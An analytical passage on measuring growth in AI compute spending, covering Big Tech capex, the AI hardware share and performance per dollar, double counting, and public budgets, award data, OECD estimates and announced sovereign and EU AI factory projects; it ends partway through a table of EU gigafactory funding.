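Fitzgerald puts the four companies' total spending for the third quarter of 2026, including Amazon's finance leases, at just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Using the $75.9 billion that 鲍 (2026) gives for Amazon in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* makes the total $207 billion, and growth is almost the same. The choice of period and companies matters more, as the table shows. Microsoft's spending includes finance leases from the third row on.

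| What is compared | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|
| 2025 with 2024, Microsoft's cash purchases only | 1.67× |
| The same, with Oracle added | 1.74× |
| 2025 with 2024, Microsoft's finance leases included | 1.67× |
| First nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025 | 1.80× |
| Third quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025 | 1.84× |
| The same, with AWS in place of all of Amazon | 1.76× |
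| The same, without Amazon | 1.68× |
| Third quarter of 2026 with the second, annualised | 2.2× |

The last row shows why a single quarter-to-quarter change is a bad basis for an annual rate. Spending rose 22% in three months, which would compound to a 2.2-fold increase over a year, but large deliveries can easily fall on either side of a quarter's end.

Growth rates can change quickly even when they compare full twelve-month periods. Amazon's (2025) release for the third quarter of 2025 implies growth of 1.78× over the previous twelve months. The cash flows in Amazon (2026) imply growth of 1.64× for the twelve months to June 2026, and three months later the rate was back up to 1.82×. Capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 2.2 times the $34.2 billion that CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) gives for a year earlier. Amazon's cloud business did not slow down and speed up that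 much in a few months. None of these rates is more correct than the others, but a growth rate for "2026" is hard to interpret without the dates it covers.

Mixing fiscal and calendar years causes only a small error. Microsoft's cash purchases were $64.6 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025 and $83.1 billion in calendar year 2025. Adding the lower figure to the other companies' calendar-year figures would make the 2025 total 5% too low. Making the same mistake in both years would leave the growth factor at 1.67×.

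Estimates that cover more companies usually show faster growth, because the added companies are smaller and started spending later. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle spent about $7 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. CoreWeave has forecast spending of $30–35 billion for 2026. Adding Chinese companies makes less difference. Tencent roughly tripled its capex in 2024, to 77 billion yuan ($11 billion), and Alibaba spent about 86 billion yuan ($12 billion) in the financial year that ended in March 2025. Including both would raise the 2024 growth factor from 1.57× to about 1.63×. ByteDance, which may well be a bigger buyer than either, is privately owned and doesn't publish comparable accounts.

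### Estimating the AI share

Companies don't disclose what they spend on AI, so analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI does this for Microsoft and Meta by comparing their capital spending with what they probably paid Nvidia. These two are the easiest to estimate because they rely mainly on Nvidia's chips, whereas Google and Amazon use large numbers of their own chips.

The estimate multiplies each company's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue by that revenue and divides the result by the company's capex. Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Analysts' estimates put Microsoft's share at 21%, or $24 billion, which is 32% of its capex including finance leases. Meta's 11% share comes to almost $13 billion, also 32% of its capex. In Epoch AI's own calculation, the ratio climbed quickly through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024.

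For 2025 the ratio is less informative. Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $200 billion, so an 11% share would mean that Meta spent $22 billion with Nvidia, or 30% of its $72 billion capex. The 13% share that Epoch AI adopted raises the ratio to 36%. That figure may well be right, but Epoch AI chose the higher share on the assumption that AI was taking up more of Meta's budget, so the ratio isn't evidence that it did. Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates chip purchases directly from capex. It gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 and Microsoft about 18%, which would leave the ratio near 30% for both.

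The 30% estimate of AI's share of capex is a minimum because it counts only Nvidia's sales, not AMD's chips, the companies' own chips, much of the rest of each server, or the buildings and power equipment. If AI data centres split spending between equipment and buildings as Alphabet recently has, every $30 of equipment would come with another $16 of buildings. That would bring the share to about 46%, and the true figure for 2024 was probably higher.

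The same method doesn't work for Google, whose total spending on data centres for its own TPU chips was, by Epoch AI's estimate, several times the $12–13 billion it paid for the chips in 2025. Company managers suggest that AI's share of capex is high but don't give a figure. Alphabet describes the "vast majority" of its capex as infrastructure to support AI, and Amazon attributes most of its recent increase to AI. Both companies have reasons to describe ordinary cloud servers as AI spending when investors ask what the money is for.

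The division between long-lived and short-lived assets is more useful. Short-lived assets, mainly processors and graphics chips, made up about three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier. Spending on them rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion, or 1.95×, while total capex rose 1.30×. Some of this money went on ordinary servers, and some of the increase went on more expensive parts. 陆 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉* that the total included higher memory and storage costs. Even so, the number of machines Microsoft bought almost certainly grew much faster than its capex.

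Alphabet's figures can't be compared in the same way. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that about 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 spending was for servers and 40% for data centres and networking. The 65% for the third quarter includes networking as well as servers, so the two figures could describe the same mix of purchases.

### From money to compute

When spending means total capex, the identity that links spending to compute needs one more term:

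growth in compute bought = growth in capex × growth in the share spent on AI hardware × growth in performance per dollar

The last term can come from the supercomputer data. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5× a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9×, so performance per dollar grew 2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32× a year. If capex grows 1.84× and the AI hardware share stays fixed, compute purchases grow

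1.84 × 1 × 1.32 ≈ 2.4× a year

This is slightly too high because Pilz and colleagues measured costs in 2025 dollars. Allowing for inflation of about 4% a year lowers the gain per current dollar to about 1.27× and the result to 2.3×.

The other terms matter far more than inflation does. The table keeps capex growth at 1.84× and varies them.

| AI hardware share of capex | Performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought |
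|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.32× | 2.4× |
| Rises from 30% to 36% | 1.32× | 2.9× |
| Unchanged | 1.45×, as for chips sold in 2023–25 | 2.7× |
| Unchanged | 1.01×, if chips also cost 30% more | 1.9× |
| Rises from 30% to 36% | 1.01×, if chips also cost 30% more | 2.2× |

A 30% rise in the purchase price of chips would cancel a year of technical progress. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a graphics chip had risen by about 30% that year. Higher rents increase the income of companies that already own chips, but they affect the conversion from spending to computing power only if Nvidia and other suppliers also charge more. More expensive memory, which Microsoft has reported, does raise the cost of new machines.

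Data from 2025 give a partial test. The four companies' capex grew 1.67× that year. With a fixed AI hardware share, their compute purchases should have grown about 2.2× if performance per dollar rose by roughly the historical 30%, or 2.4× if it rose by 45%. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of compute newly installed worldwide grew 2.7×. The AI hardware share would have had to rise by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25 to explain the difference, for example from 30% to between 33% and 37%. That is plausible, although the 2.7× covers all buyers worldwide, including smaller cloud companies that were also expanding quickly.

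The assumption of a fixed share fails badly over a longer period. Capex grew 1.34× a year between 2019 and 2025. Multiplying this by the 1.33× annual gain in performance per dollar for leading private systems gives compute growth of about 1.8× a year, far below the 2.7× that Pilz and colleagues measured for private capacity. If these four companies' compute also grew 2.7× a year, the share of their capex going to AI hardware must have risen about twelvefold in six years, perhaps from 3% to 36%. The 3% starting point is realistic, because Nvidia's entire data centre revenue in the year to January 2020 was about $3 billion, less than 5% of the four companies' 2019 capex.

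Most of the rapid growth in private compute since 2019 didn't require equally rapid growth in total capital spending. Companies moved money to AI from other uses while chips improved. They can't repeat this shift, because a share that has risen from 3% to 36% can't triple again when companies must also pay for buildings and power equipment. Private compute can keep growing at the old rate only if total capital spending grows faster than it did before 2024 or if chips improve faster.

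### Guidance and actual spending

Companies also publish guidance, a forecast of their own capex for the year. By October 2026, the four companies' guidance for 2026 totaled $720–740 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, describes a total of this size as nearly three times the level two years earlier, which is about 1.7× a year. The guidance implies growth of 1.76× to 1.80× from 2025, when spending was about $410 billion, including Microsoft's finance leases.

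The sum combines different definitions. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, Meta's includes lease principal, and Microsoft's includes the full value of new finance leases. The sum also leaves the last quarter to be filled in, as the next table (in billions of dollars) shows.

| | Guidance at start of 2026 | Guidance in October | Spent by end of September | Left for fourth quarter | Spent in third quarter |
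|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 172 | 48 | 76 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132 | 63–73 | 51 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 86 | 49–59 | 35 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 170 | about 120 | about 50 | 45 |

The total left for the fourth quarter, $210–230 billion, is close to the third quarter's total of about $207 billion, but to match the individual figures, Meta would have to raise its spending by at least 40% in three months and Amazon would have to cut its spending by more than a third. Such a cut seems unlikely because Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, unless an unusual number of bills fell due in the third quarter. If Amazon spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be near $250 billion. Meta could just as easily spend less than its figure, so the errors may partly cancel.

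Guidance given at the start of the year has mostly been too low. The midpoints in January added up to about $645 billion, including Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft, which implied growth of 1.57×. By October the midpoint was $730 billion. Forecasts made late in the year are closer. Three quarters of the way through 2025, Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, and it spent $128 billion.

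Spending can also fall short of forecasts because equipment or buildings arrive late. Microsoft had forecast spending of more than $50 billion for the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). It then cut its guidance for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, citing delays in capacity that other companies were to deliver. Such delays postpone spending but don't necessarily reduce it.

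Long-term commitments are an even less direct measure of actual investment. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026 and another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not begun. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that these stretch past 2031. They cover energy and inventory as well as data centres, so only part of the money will count as capex, and that part will appear in the accounts over many years.

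Press reports about single projects can be wrong by a factor of two. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the Stargate site in Abilene. Epoch AI points out that these chips cost less than $50,000 each, including servers and networking, so the total would be about $20 billion. Oracle's total capital spending in the four quarters to November 2025 was only about $35 billion.

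Fitzgerald considers it likely that the four companies will spend $1 trillion in 2027, which is only 1.37 times $730 billion. With a fixed AI share and the usual gains per dollar, their compute purchases would grow about 1.8×. Even that would strain their finances. Their combined twelve-month free cash flow fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. The companies can borrow or sell shares, but they can no longer fund growth of 80% a year from the cash their businesses produce.

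### Landlords, cloud companies and tenants

Several companies can report spending on the same data centre. At Abilene, the investors Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the computing equipment, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity. The cost of the project is what the owners spend on the buildings plus what Oracle spends on equipment. Adding OpenAI's payments to Oracle would count the equipment twice, because Oracle recovers its investment through those payments. A total that covers only Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would omit the site.

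Oracle's accounts also understate the cost of its data centres, because it leases its buildings and pays nothing on the leases until the landlord hands over a finished site. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore buys more compute than a dollar of Meta's.

The most common way to count money twice is to add AI developers' compute budgets to cloud companies' capex. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Nearly all of that is rent for machines that other companies count, or have already counted, in their own capex, so adding it to the four companies' guidance would inflate the total by about 7%. Similarly, Anthropic is to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, whose chips xAI had already bought.

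Large cloud companies also rent computing capacity from each other. Meta has signed contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Alphabet has rented outside capacity because it couldn't build fast enough. If the customer treats the contract as an ordinary service, only the owner's capex includes the chips. But if a company such as Microsoft records a contract with a smaller cloud company as a finance lease, both companies' totals can include the same chips. This possible double counting is a good reason to use cash purchases when adding CoreWeave's or Oracle's spending to that of the four largest firms, even though cash purchases understate Microsoft's expansion.

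Joint projects can cause the opposite error. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Meta is contributing about $8 billion. Outside investors are providing the other $33 billion, which doesn't appear in Meta's capex during construction. If such arrangements become more common, the four companies' capex will grow more slowly than the construction done for them.

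Public budgets overlap with company capital spending when a ministry rents servers from Amazon or Microsoft. Adding the rent to the companies' capital spending would count the investment twice, and comparing the two would mean comparing a rental fee with the purchase price of the servers.

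## Government budgets, contracts and official statistics

Public money for computing appears in budget laws, records of contracts and grants, and national accounts. Governments don't report spending on AI computing the way listed companies report capital expenditure, and none of these sources has a category for AI chips. Each can still give a growth rate, but usually for something broader or narrower than compute.

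### From request to payment

In the United States, money for a public supercomputer goes through four stages. The president requests an amount, and Congress appropriates the amount an agency may commit. The agency obligates the money when it signs a contract or awards a grant, and it pays as the supplier delivers. These payments correspond to cash purchases in company accounts.

The Department of Energy's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme pays for two of the largest public machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, so its budget is useful to follow. The table shows the programme's requests and appropriations in millions of dollars, from the department's *FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022) to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. US fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.

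| Fiscal year | Request | Change | Appropriation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,068.7 | – | 1,068.0 | – |
| 2024 | 1,126.0 | +5.4% | 1,016.0 | −4.9% |
| 2025 | 1,152.7 | +2.4% | 1,036.2 | +2.0% |
| 2026 | 1,016.0 | −11.9% | 1,116.3 | +7.7% |
| 2027 | 1,104.4 | +8.7% | – | – |

Requests and appropriations moved in opposite directions in two years out of three. The Department of Energy's *FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023) raised the request for 2024, but Congress cut the programme's funding. The department's *Budget in Brief* requested far less for 2026 than the Department of Energy (2024) had requested for 2025, but Congress increased the funding. From 2023 to 2026, requests fell 1.7% a year while appropriations rose 1.5% a year.

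Comparing one year's request with the previous year's appropriation gives a third result. The department presents its 2027 request this way, as 1.1% below the 2026 appropriation, but the request is 8.7% above the 2026 request.

Obligations usually stay close to appropriations. The programme obligated $1,018 million in fiscal 2024, according to the U.S. government's budget appendix for 2026, almost exactly what Congress had provided. The appendix doesn't list payments by programme, but a neighbouring Department of Energy account, for miscellaneous defence activities, shows how far they can diverge. It began fiscal 2024 with $2,288 million of unpaid obligations, added $1,653 million, cancelled $80 million and ended with $1,343 million still unpaid. Its payments were therefore

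2,288 + 1,653 − 80 − 1,343 = $2,518 million

That is 52% more than it newly obligated. For 2025, the appendix projected that the account's obligations would rise 26% and its payments only 2%. For 2026, it projected that obligations would rise 6% and payments would fall 12%.

The computing programme's payments would not measure compute even if they were recorded perfectly. About 30% of its budget goes to research in fields such as mathematics, software and quantum computing, and much of the rest pays for running machines and networks. The budget for its two largest computing centres grew 8% in 2026, from $475 million to $513 million, and the department requested $490 million for 2027. Frontier's hardware alone cost about $600 million, more than that budget provides in a year, so capacity can jump when a new machine arrives even if the budget barely changes. The programme's spending also excludes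 El Capitan, because the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons pays for it.

New funding can also fall outside the programme's budget line. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reports that the administration wants $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Office of AI and Quantum, to support three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. Adding this to the programme's request would turn a 1.1% cut into growth of 2.1×, although some of the money is for quantum computing. Congress originally appropriated this money for hydrogen projects, in an infrastructure law passed under President Biden. A series based on the original appropriations would therefore record it years earlier, as hydrogen funding, while a series based on obligations would record it as computing only when the office signs contracts. The office may not sign any, since the House's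 spending bill left it unfunded, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

### Counting AI contracts and grants

Analysts can also search government records for individual AI awards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, does this for the US and several European countries.

The US figures record obligations, not payments, under contracts, grants and "other transaction agreements", which are deals outside the normal purchasing rules. If AI work first appears partway through an award, the analysts count only the obligations after that point, so a data-processing contract signed in 2018 that added AI work in 2021 would count from 2021. As Stanford HAI describes it, the method doesn't divide those later obligations between AI and ordinary software, so recorded spending can rise because agencies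 add some AI to contracts they would have kept anyway.

Stanford HAI finds $20.4 billion of awards in the US from 2013 to 2024, and about $3.7 billion in Europe. It reports the two regions separately for two reasons. The European figures cover contracts but not grants, because most European countries have no comparable grant data. They also come from public tender databases, which often give the maximum value of a multi-year agreement instead of what the government spent.

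Stanford HAI publishes these figures as running totals, so each year's amount is that year's total minus the previous year's. The US figures are in billions of dollars, and the total includes other transaction agreements.

| Year | Grants | Contracts | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 1.24 | 1.5× |
| 2021 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 2.44 | 2.0× |
| 2022 | 3.35 | 0.58 | 4.00 | 1.6× |
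| 2023 | 4.02 | 0.64 | 4.87 | 1.2× |
| 2024 | 5.05 | 0.69 | 5.85 | 1.2× |

US awards grew 1.5× a year on average between 2019 and 2024, but only 1.2× a year by the end of that period. (The cumulative total grew 1.4× in 2024.) Nearly all the increase came from grants, while contracts have not grown since 2021. In 2024, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services awarded 79% of the grants. These agencies mainly fund research by universities and hospitals, so hardware purchases are more likely to appear in the contracts.

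In another count of US awards, the Brookings Institution found that federal AI spending rose by $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023, whereas the AI Index figures rose by $0.9 billion in 2023. The most likely reason for the gap is that Brookings included the maximum potential value of contracts, while the AI Index counts the money agencies have committed.

### How one award can dominate a year

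Britain's awards came to $454 million in 2024, 28% of its total since 2013. The running totals imply an even larger amount in 2021, so the 2024 figure does not by itself show rapid acceleration. The next table is also in billions of dollars.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Other European countries | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.25 |

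British awards fell 9% a year when measured from 2021 but grew 2.4× a year when measured from 2022. The choice of starting year also affects the estimate for Europe as a whole, where awards grew 1.2× a year from 2021 with Britain included and about 1.8× without it.

A few very large awards probably explain these jumps. Britain's median AI contract was worth less than $500,000. At that size, it would take more than 900 contracts to reach $454 million, but Britain awarded only 738 in all twelve years, so some of the 2024 contracts must have been many times larger than the median.

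Suppose one of the contracts was a four-year agreement with a maximum value of $200 million. Excluding it would reduce the 2024 total to $254 million and turn growth of almost 1.6× into a fall of 12%. Spreading it evenly over four years would give a 2024 total of $304 million, or growth of about 5%. Actual spending would be lower still if departments bought less than the maximum. Germany's 2024 total of $207 million, about three times the previous year's, could be inflated in the same way.

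### What the award totals leave out

The AI Index misses much of the public spending on computing, as the Energy Department's budget shows. The Index counts about $810 million in AI contracts and other transaction agreements that US agencies awarded in 2024, 74% of it from the Defense Department. The Energy Department isn't among the six largest funders, and all the agencies outside those six together awarded about $39 million, less than 5% of the total. Yet Congress gave the Energy Department's open-science computing programme over $1 billion that year.

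This is probably because private contractors and universities run most of the national laboratories and buy the machines themselves, usually under the heading of high-performance computing. El Capitan's hardware cost about $600 million, nearly as much as all the AI contracts that the AI Index found in the US in 2024. The Energy Department also awarded about $310 million in AI grants in 2024, but these mostly support research rather than the laboratories' large machines.

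Public procurement records also exclude classified contracts. That could be a large omission for the US, because much of the visible contract spending comes from the Defense Department. European tenders for supercomputers that don't mention AI would be missing too.

Most of the funding the AI Index counts does not go to hardware. The median US grant was $304,000. Colossus cost an estimated $35,000 or so per chip, including each chip's share of servers and networking, and at that price the whole grant would buy fewer than nine chips. Researchers also spend much of their grant money on salaries. The award totals are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast governments have increased AI research funding, but a poor guide to how much computing capacity that funding buys.

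### The OECD's estimates

The OECD has tried to measure public and private AI investment in a single framework. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) estimates that EU countries invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, of which €188 billion was private and €69 billion public. The estimate covers ten kinds of spending in four groups: skills, research and development, data and equipment, and other intangible assets such as brands and product design. Under this very broad definition, the pay of IT specialists makes up 39% of the total and computer hardware only 6%.

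To estimate each item, they take a country's total spending on it, mostly from official statistics, and multiply by an AI share. For computer hardware, the calculation is

AI hardware investment = total computer hardware investment × (AI patents / ICT patents)

where ICT patents are those in information and communication technology. In Germany the patent ratio was 0.205 in 2021, so the method treats about a fifth of the country's €11.2 billion of computer purchases as AI investment, or €2.3 billion. It assumes that the AI share of patents matches the AI share of products on the market, and that buyers divide their spending in the same proportion.

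This assumption fails badly in countries with few patents. Lithuania's ratio was 1.33, so its estimated AI hardware investment is larger than its total investment in computer hardware. A ratio above 1 is possible because some AI patents fall outside the ICT category. Romania's ratio was zero, so its estimated AI hardware investment is also zero. When Fonteneau and colleagues average the patent ratio with the share of IT specialists who work on AI, Romania's estimate rises to €1.5 billion. The total for all EU hardware falls by only 7%, so the EU figure is more stable than the national ones.

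Hardware can be separated from the other items, and for 2023 it can also be split by sector, into about €12.5 billion private and €2.7 billion public. This is the closest official statistics come to comparing public and private purchases of AI compute. But the hardware figures include laptops, desktops and storage as well as servers. The combined €15 billion is about a third of Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue in the year to January 2024, which is far too much for the EU to have spent on AI chips alone.

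The sector labels are unreliable too. Fonteneau and colleagues define the public sector as three industries: public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. A private hospital therefore counts as public, while a state-owned research institute can count as private if statisticians class its work as scientific research. Five countries, including Germany, had no figure for public-sector hardware. Together they account for a quarter of the EU's estimated AI hardware investment. The team estimated Germany's public share from those of Austria and Sweden.

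The full estimate exists only for 2023. A narrower series, which excludes the pay of IT specialists and university teachers, runs from 2015 to 2023. In that series, hardware investment rose 107% between 2019 and 2023, or 1.2× a year, but Fonteneau and colleagues don't split this growth between public and private buyers. The series also reflects changes in patents as well as spending. Its estimate for data and equipment fell in 2023, when Nvidia's AI sales were surging, largely because the AI share of patents had fallen.

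Older estimates can't be used to extend the series back in time. The European Commission's research service put the EU's AI investment in 2020 at €12.7–16 billion, using a similar framework but different data. Comparing the midpoint of that range with the OECD's €257 billion would imply growth of 2.6× a year. This is close to the growth rate of private compute, but only by coincidence, because almost all of the apparent growth comes from the change in method.

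The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes plans to update the estimates for 2024 and 2025. Revised international rules for national accounts, adopted in March 2025, recognise AI as an asset for the first time, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national figures by 2029 or 2030. The rules classify AI systems as a kind of software, so AI chips will still be counted as computer hardware.

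### Comparing public awards with private funding

Public AI awards are often compared with private investment in AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) compares the $20.4 billion of US awards from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of US private investment in 2025 alone, a ratio of 14 to 1. This ratio understates the gap because it sets twelve years of public awards against one year of private investment. Using only the $5.85 billion awarded in 2024 raises the ratio to 49 to 1.

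Neither ratio compares spending on compute. Private investment here means money that investors put into AI companies, for example by buying shares in a start-up. The company can spend it on salaries, advertising or computing, or keep it in the bank. The figure also excludes most of the capital spending of the largest technology companies, because until recently they paid for their data centres mainly out of revenue.

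Adding private investment to capital spending counts some of the money twice, as does adding AI developers' compute budgets to capital spending. If investors put $10 billion into a developer, which spends $6 billion of it renting chips that a cloud company bought for $5 billion, private investment and capital spending add up to $15 billion, but only $5 billion went on hardware.

The gap is much smaller in the OECD's figures, which compare the same kinds of spending in both sectors. In the EU, private hardware investment was about 4.5 times public hardware investment in 2023. For the US, Fonteneau and colleagues split only research and development by sector, and private spending was just under three times public spending. Their estimate of public AI research in the US, about €23 billion, is five times the AI Index total for all US awards that year. Part of this difference arises because they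 classify research by who carries it out, while the AI Index counts government awards. These estimates are too far apart to establish how many times larger private AI investment is than public investment.

### Growth rates the records support

The US has the best records, but they support only narrow conclusions. Federal AI awards grew by a factor of 1.5 a year from 2019 to 2024, mostly because of research grants. Appropriations for the Energy Department's open-science computing programme grew 1.5% a year from 2023 to 2026, which was probably less than inflation.

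If the programme spent a fixed share of its budget on AI hardware and performance per dollar rose by the same 45% a year, its compute purchases would grow about 1.5× a year (1.015 × 1.45). This is below the 1.9× a year that Pilz and colleagues found for leading public machines, but their data cover 2019 to early 2025 and include other agencies and countries. A programme that buys a large machine only every few years also may not follow such a trend closely. Neither US figure can represent all federal spending on compute, because no public record combines the Energy Department's machines with those of the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and federally funded universities.

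Britain's awards are too erratic to give a trend. The OECD's figure for AI hardware in the EU, 1.2× a year, is based on patent shares and combines the public and private sectors, so it can't serve as a public growth rate. Including money that governments have announced but not yet appropriated would make growth look faster in both places, but an announcement comes at an even earlier stage than a budget request.

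The largest gap is Chinese spending, which neither the AI Index's award data nor the OECD's estimates cover. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, counts 210 publicly owned or mixed AI supercomputers worldwide up to 2025, and 85 of them are in China.

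## Announced public computing projects

Governments usually announce a supercomputer years before it starts running, so announcements are the earliest sign of growth in public compute. They are also the least reliable, because a government can still shrink, delay or cancel the project. The main international list of announced projects is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

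### What counts as a project

CNAS applies three tests. First, a government must back the project with both a formal document, such as a law, contract or memorandum of understanding, and something of value, such as money, land, tax credits or time on a public machine. Second, the project must explicitly aim to build domestic AI capacity in the national interest. Third, it must involve a substantial investment in AI infrastructure, models or data. If the budget is disclosed, the government's contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. If not, CNAS looks for documentation of how public resources reach the project and for signs of scale, such as the amount of hardware.

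The CNAS index includes infrastructure only if it is in the country or region it serves, though a company may own or run it. The index starts on 1 December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and includes older facilities only if they have had AI upgrades or new investment since then. It excludes the United States and China, most research grants, company projects without government backing, and contracts for ready-made AI services.

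For each project, CNAS records the budget given by official sources or credible media, converted to dollars at the exchange rate of the time. The figure covers the whole project, so it can include private money, and CNAS doesn't divide it by year. A separate field shows whether the project is announced, in procurement, in development or operational.

CNAS's charts date each project by its announcement. CNAS gives no reason, but the announcement is probably the only date that nearly every project has. Many unfinished projects have no firm completion date, and governments announce new projects more reliably than they publicise the day a machine opens to users.

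### Findings to June 2026

The index listed one project in January 2023 and 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

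The CNAS index grew from one project to 184 in about three and a half years, or more than 4× a year. That rate is less informative than recent figures because CNAS excludes almost everything that existed before December 2022, so the index had to start near zero. The surge in new projects since 2024 had levelled off by 2026. Governments added 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, so the total doubled in a year while the number of new projects fell by a fifth between the two half-years. Infrastructure's share of new projects rose from 62% to 80%, but the number of new infrastructure projects barely changed, from about 32 to 33.

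Disclosed funding is far more concentrated by country than the projects are. Ten countries account for about 90% of it, and two of them, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, account for nearly two thirds of the total.

### Why the index does not give a growth rate for compute

Each project counts once, regardless of size, so Adastra2, a French supercomputer partition with 112 AMD chips, counts the same as an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A programme that pays for researchers to use an existing data centre can also count as infrastructure, although it may add no chips.

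An announced budget is a poor measure of a project's computing capacity because it can include other spending. CNAS lists $3.54 billion for the 4,000-chip Abu Dhabi cloud, or almost $900,000 per chip. Epoch AI puts the cost of similar chips, including their servers and networking, at $50,000 or less each, so 4,000 would cost at most $200 million, about 6% of the listed budget. The budget equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi allotted to its entire digital government strategy for 2025–2027, so most of it probably pays for other things. For a University of Cape Town project, by contrast, CNAS lists only a $4.2 million infrastructure grant and warns readers not to count the $78 million partnership around it.

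CNAS also cautions that its totals combine stated intentions, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because its sources don't consistently distinguish them. A rise in the total could therefore mean that governments bought more hardware or that they published more plans, and finding out which requires following individual programmes to delivery.

### The EU's AI factories

The EU's programme is the best documented. In December 2024, its supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, selected seven "AI factories", centres that offer researchers and companies computing time and technical help. EUbusiness' *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories* (2024) put the investment at €1.5 billion. EuroHPC added twelve factories in 2025, for roughly another €1 billion.

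EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) puts total investment in supercomputers and AI factories at about €10 billion for 2021–2027. The purchase budgets it lists for individual machines total €1.23 billion. The EU pays 47% of this, and national governments pay most of the rest. The remainder of the €10 billion presumably covers running costs, services, research and machines not yet ordered.

In January 2026, EuroHPC had 30,324 AI chips in operation and expected 27,104 more soon from three machines (JUPITER in Germany, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden). None of these machines was a quick response to the AI boom. EuroHPC chose the sites for JUPITER and Daedalus in June 2022. It chose sites in Ireland and Hungary at the same time, and the machines for those sites were still "in preparation" three and a half years later.

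Only three of the 19 AI factories were built around machines that EuroHPC had already planned, and none of those machines was in full production. Six were using older computers until their new ones arrived, and ten were waiting for new systems. EuroHPC planned about 25,000 advanced chips for each of the largest factories.

EuroHPC JU chose the site of the Finnish factory in December 2024, opened the tender for its new supercomputer, LUMI-AI, in May 2025 and signed the €387.8 million contract in August 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The EU pays half, and the countries in the Finnish-led consortium pay the other half. Users should get access to LUMI-AI in 2027, at least two years after the site was chosen. The factory itself opened in April 2025, using the older LUMI supercomputer. CNAS counts a factory as "operational" if some of its services are available, so a factory can qualify well before it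 gets new chips.

Smaller machines can start operating sooner. EuroHPC JU signed the €55 million contract for HammerHAI, in Stuttgart, 15 months after choosing the site, and expected the machine to start up in the second half of 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). LUMI-AI was only the sixth AI factory machine to get a contract.

### The gigafactories

The planned "AI gigafactories" account for most of the money Europe has announced. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* dates the plan to February 2025 and reports that an informal call drew 77 proposals. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that the call covers up to seven sites, with about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money.

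The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, lists the maximum EU contribution for each site in millions of euros. National governments have to match the EU contribution.

| | Sites | First phase, per site | Second phase, per site | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gigafactories | 4 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
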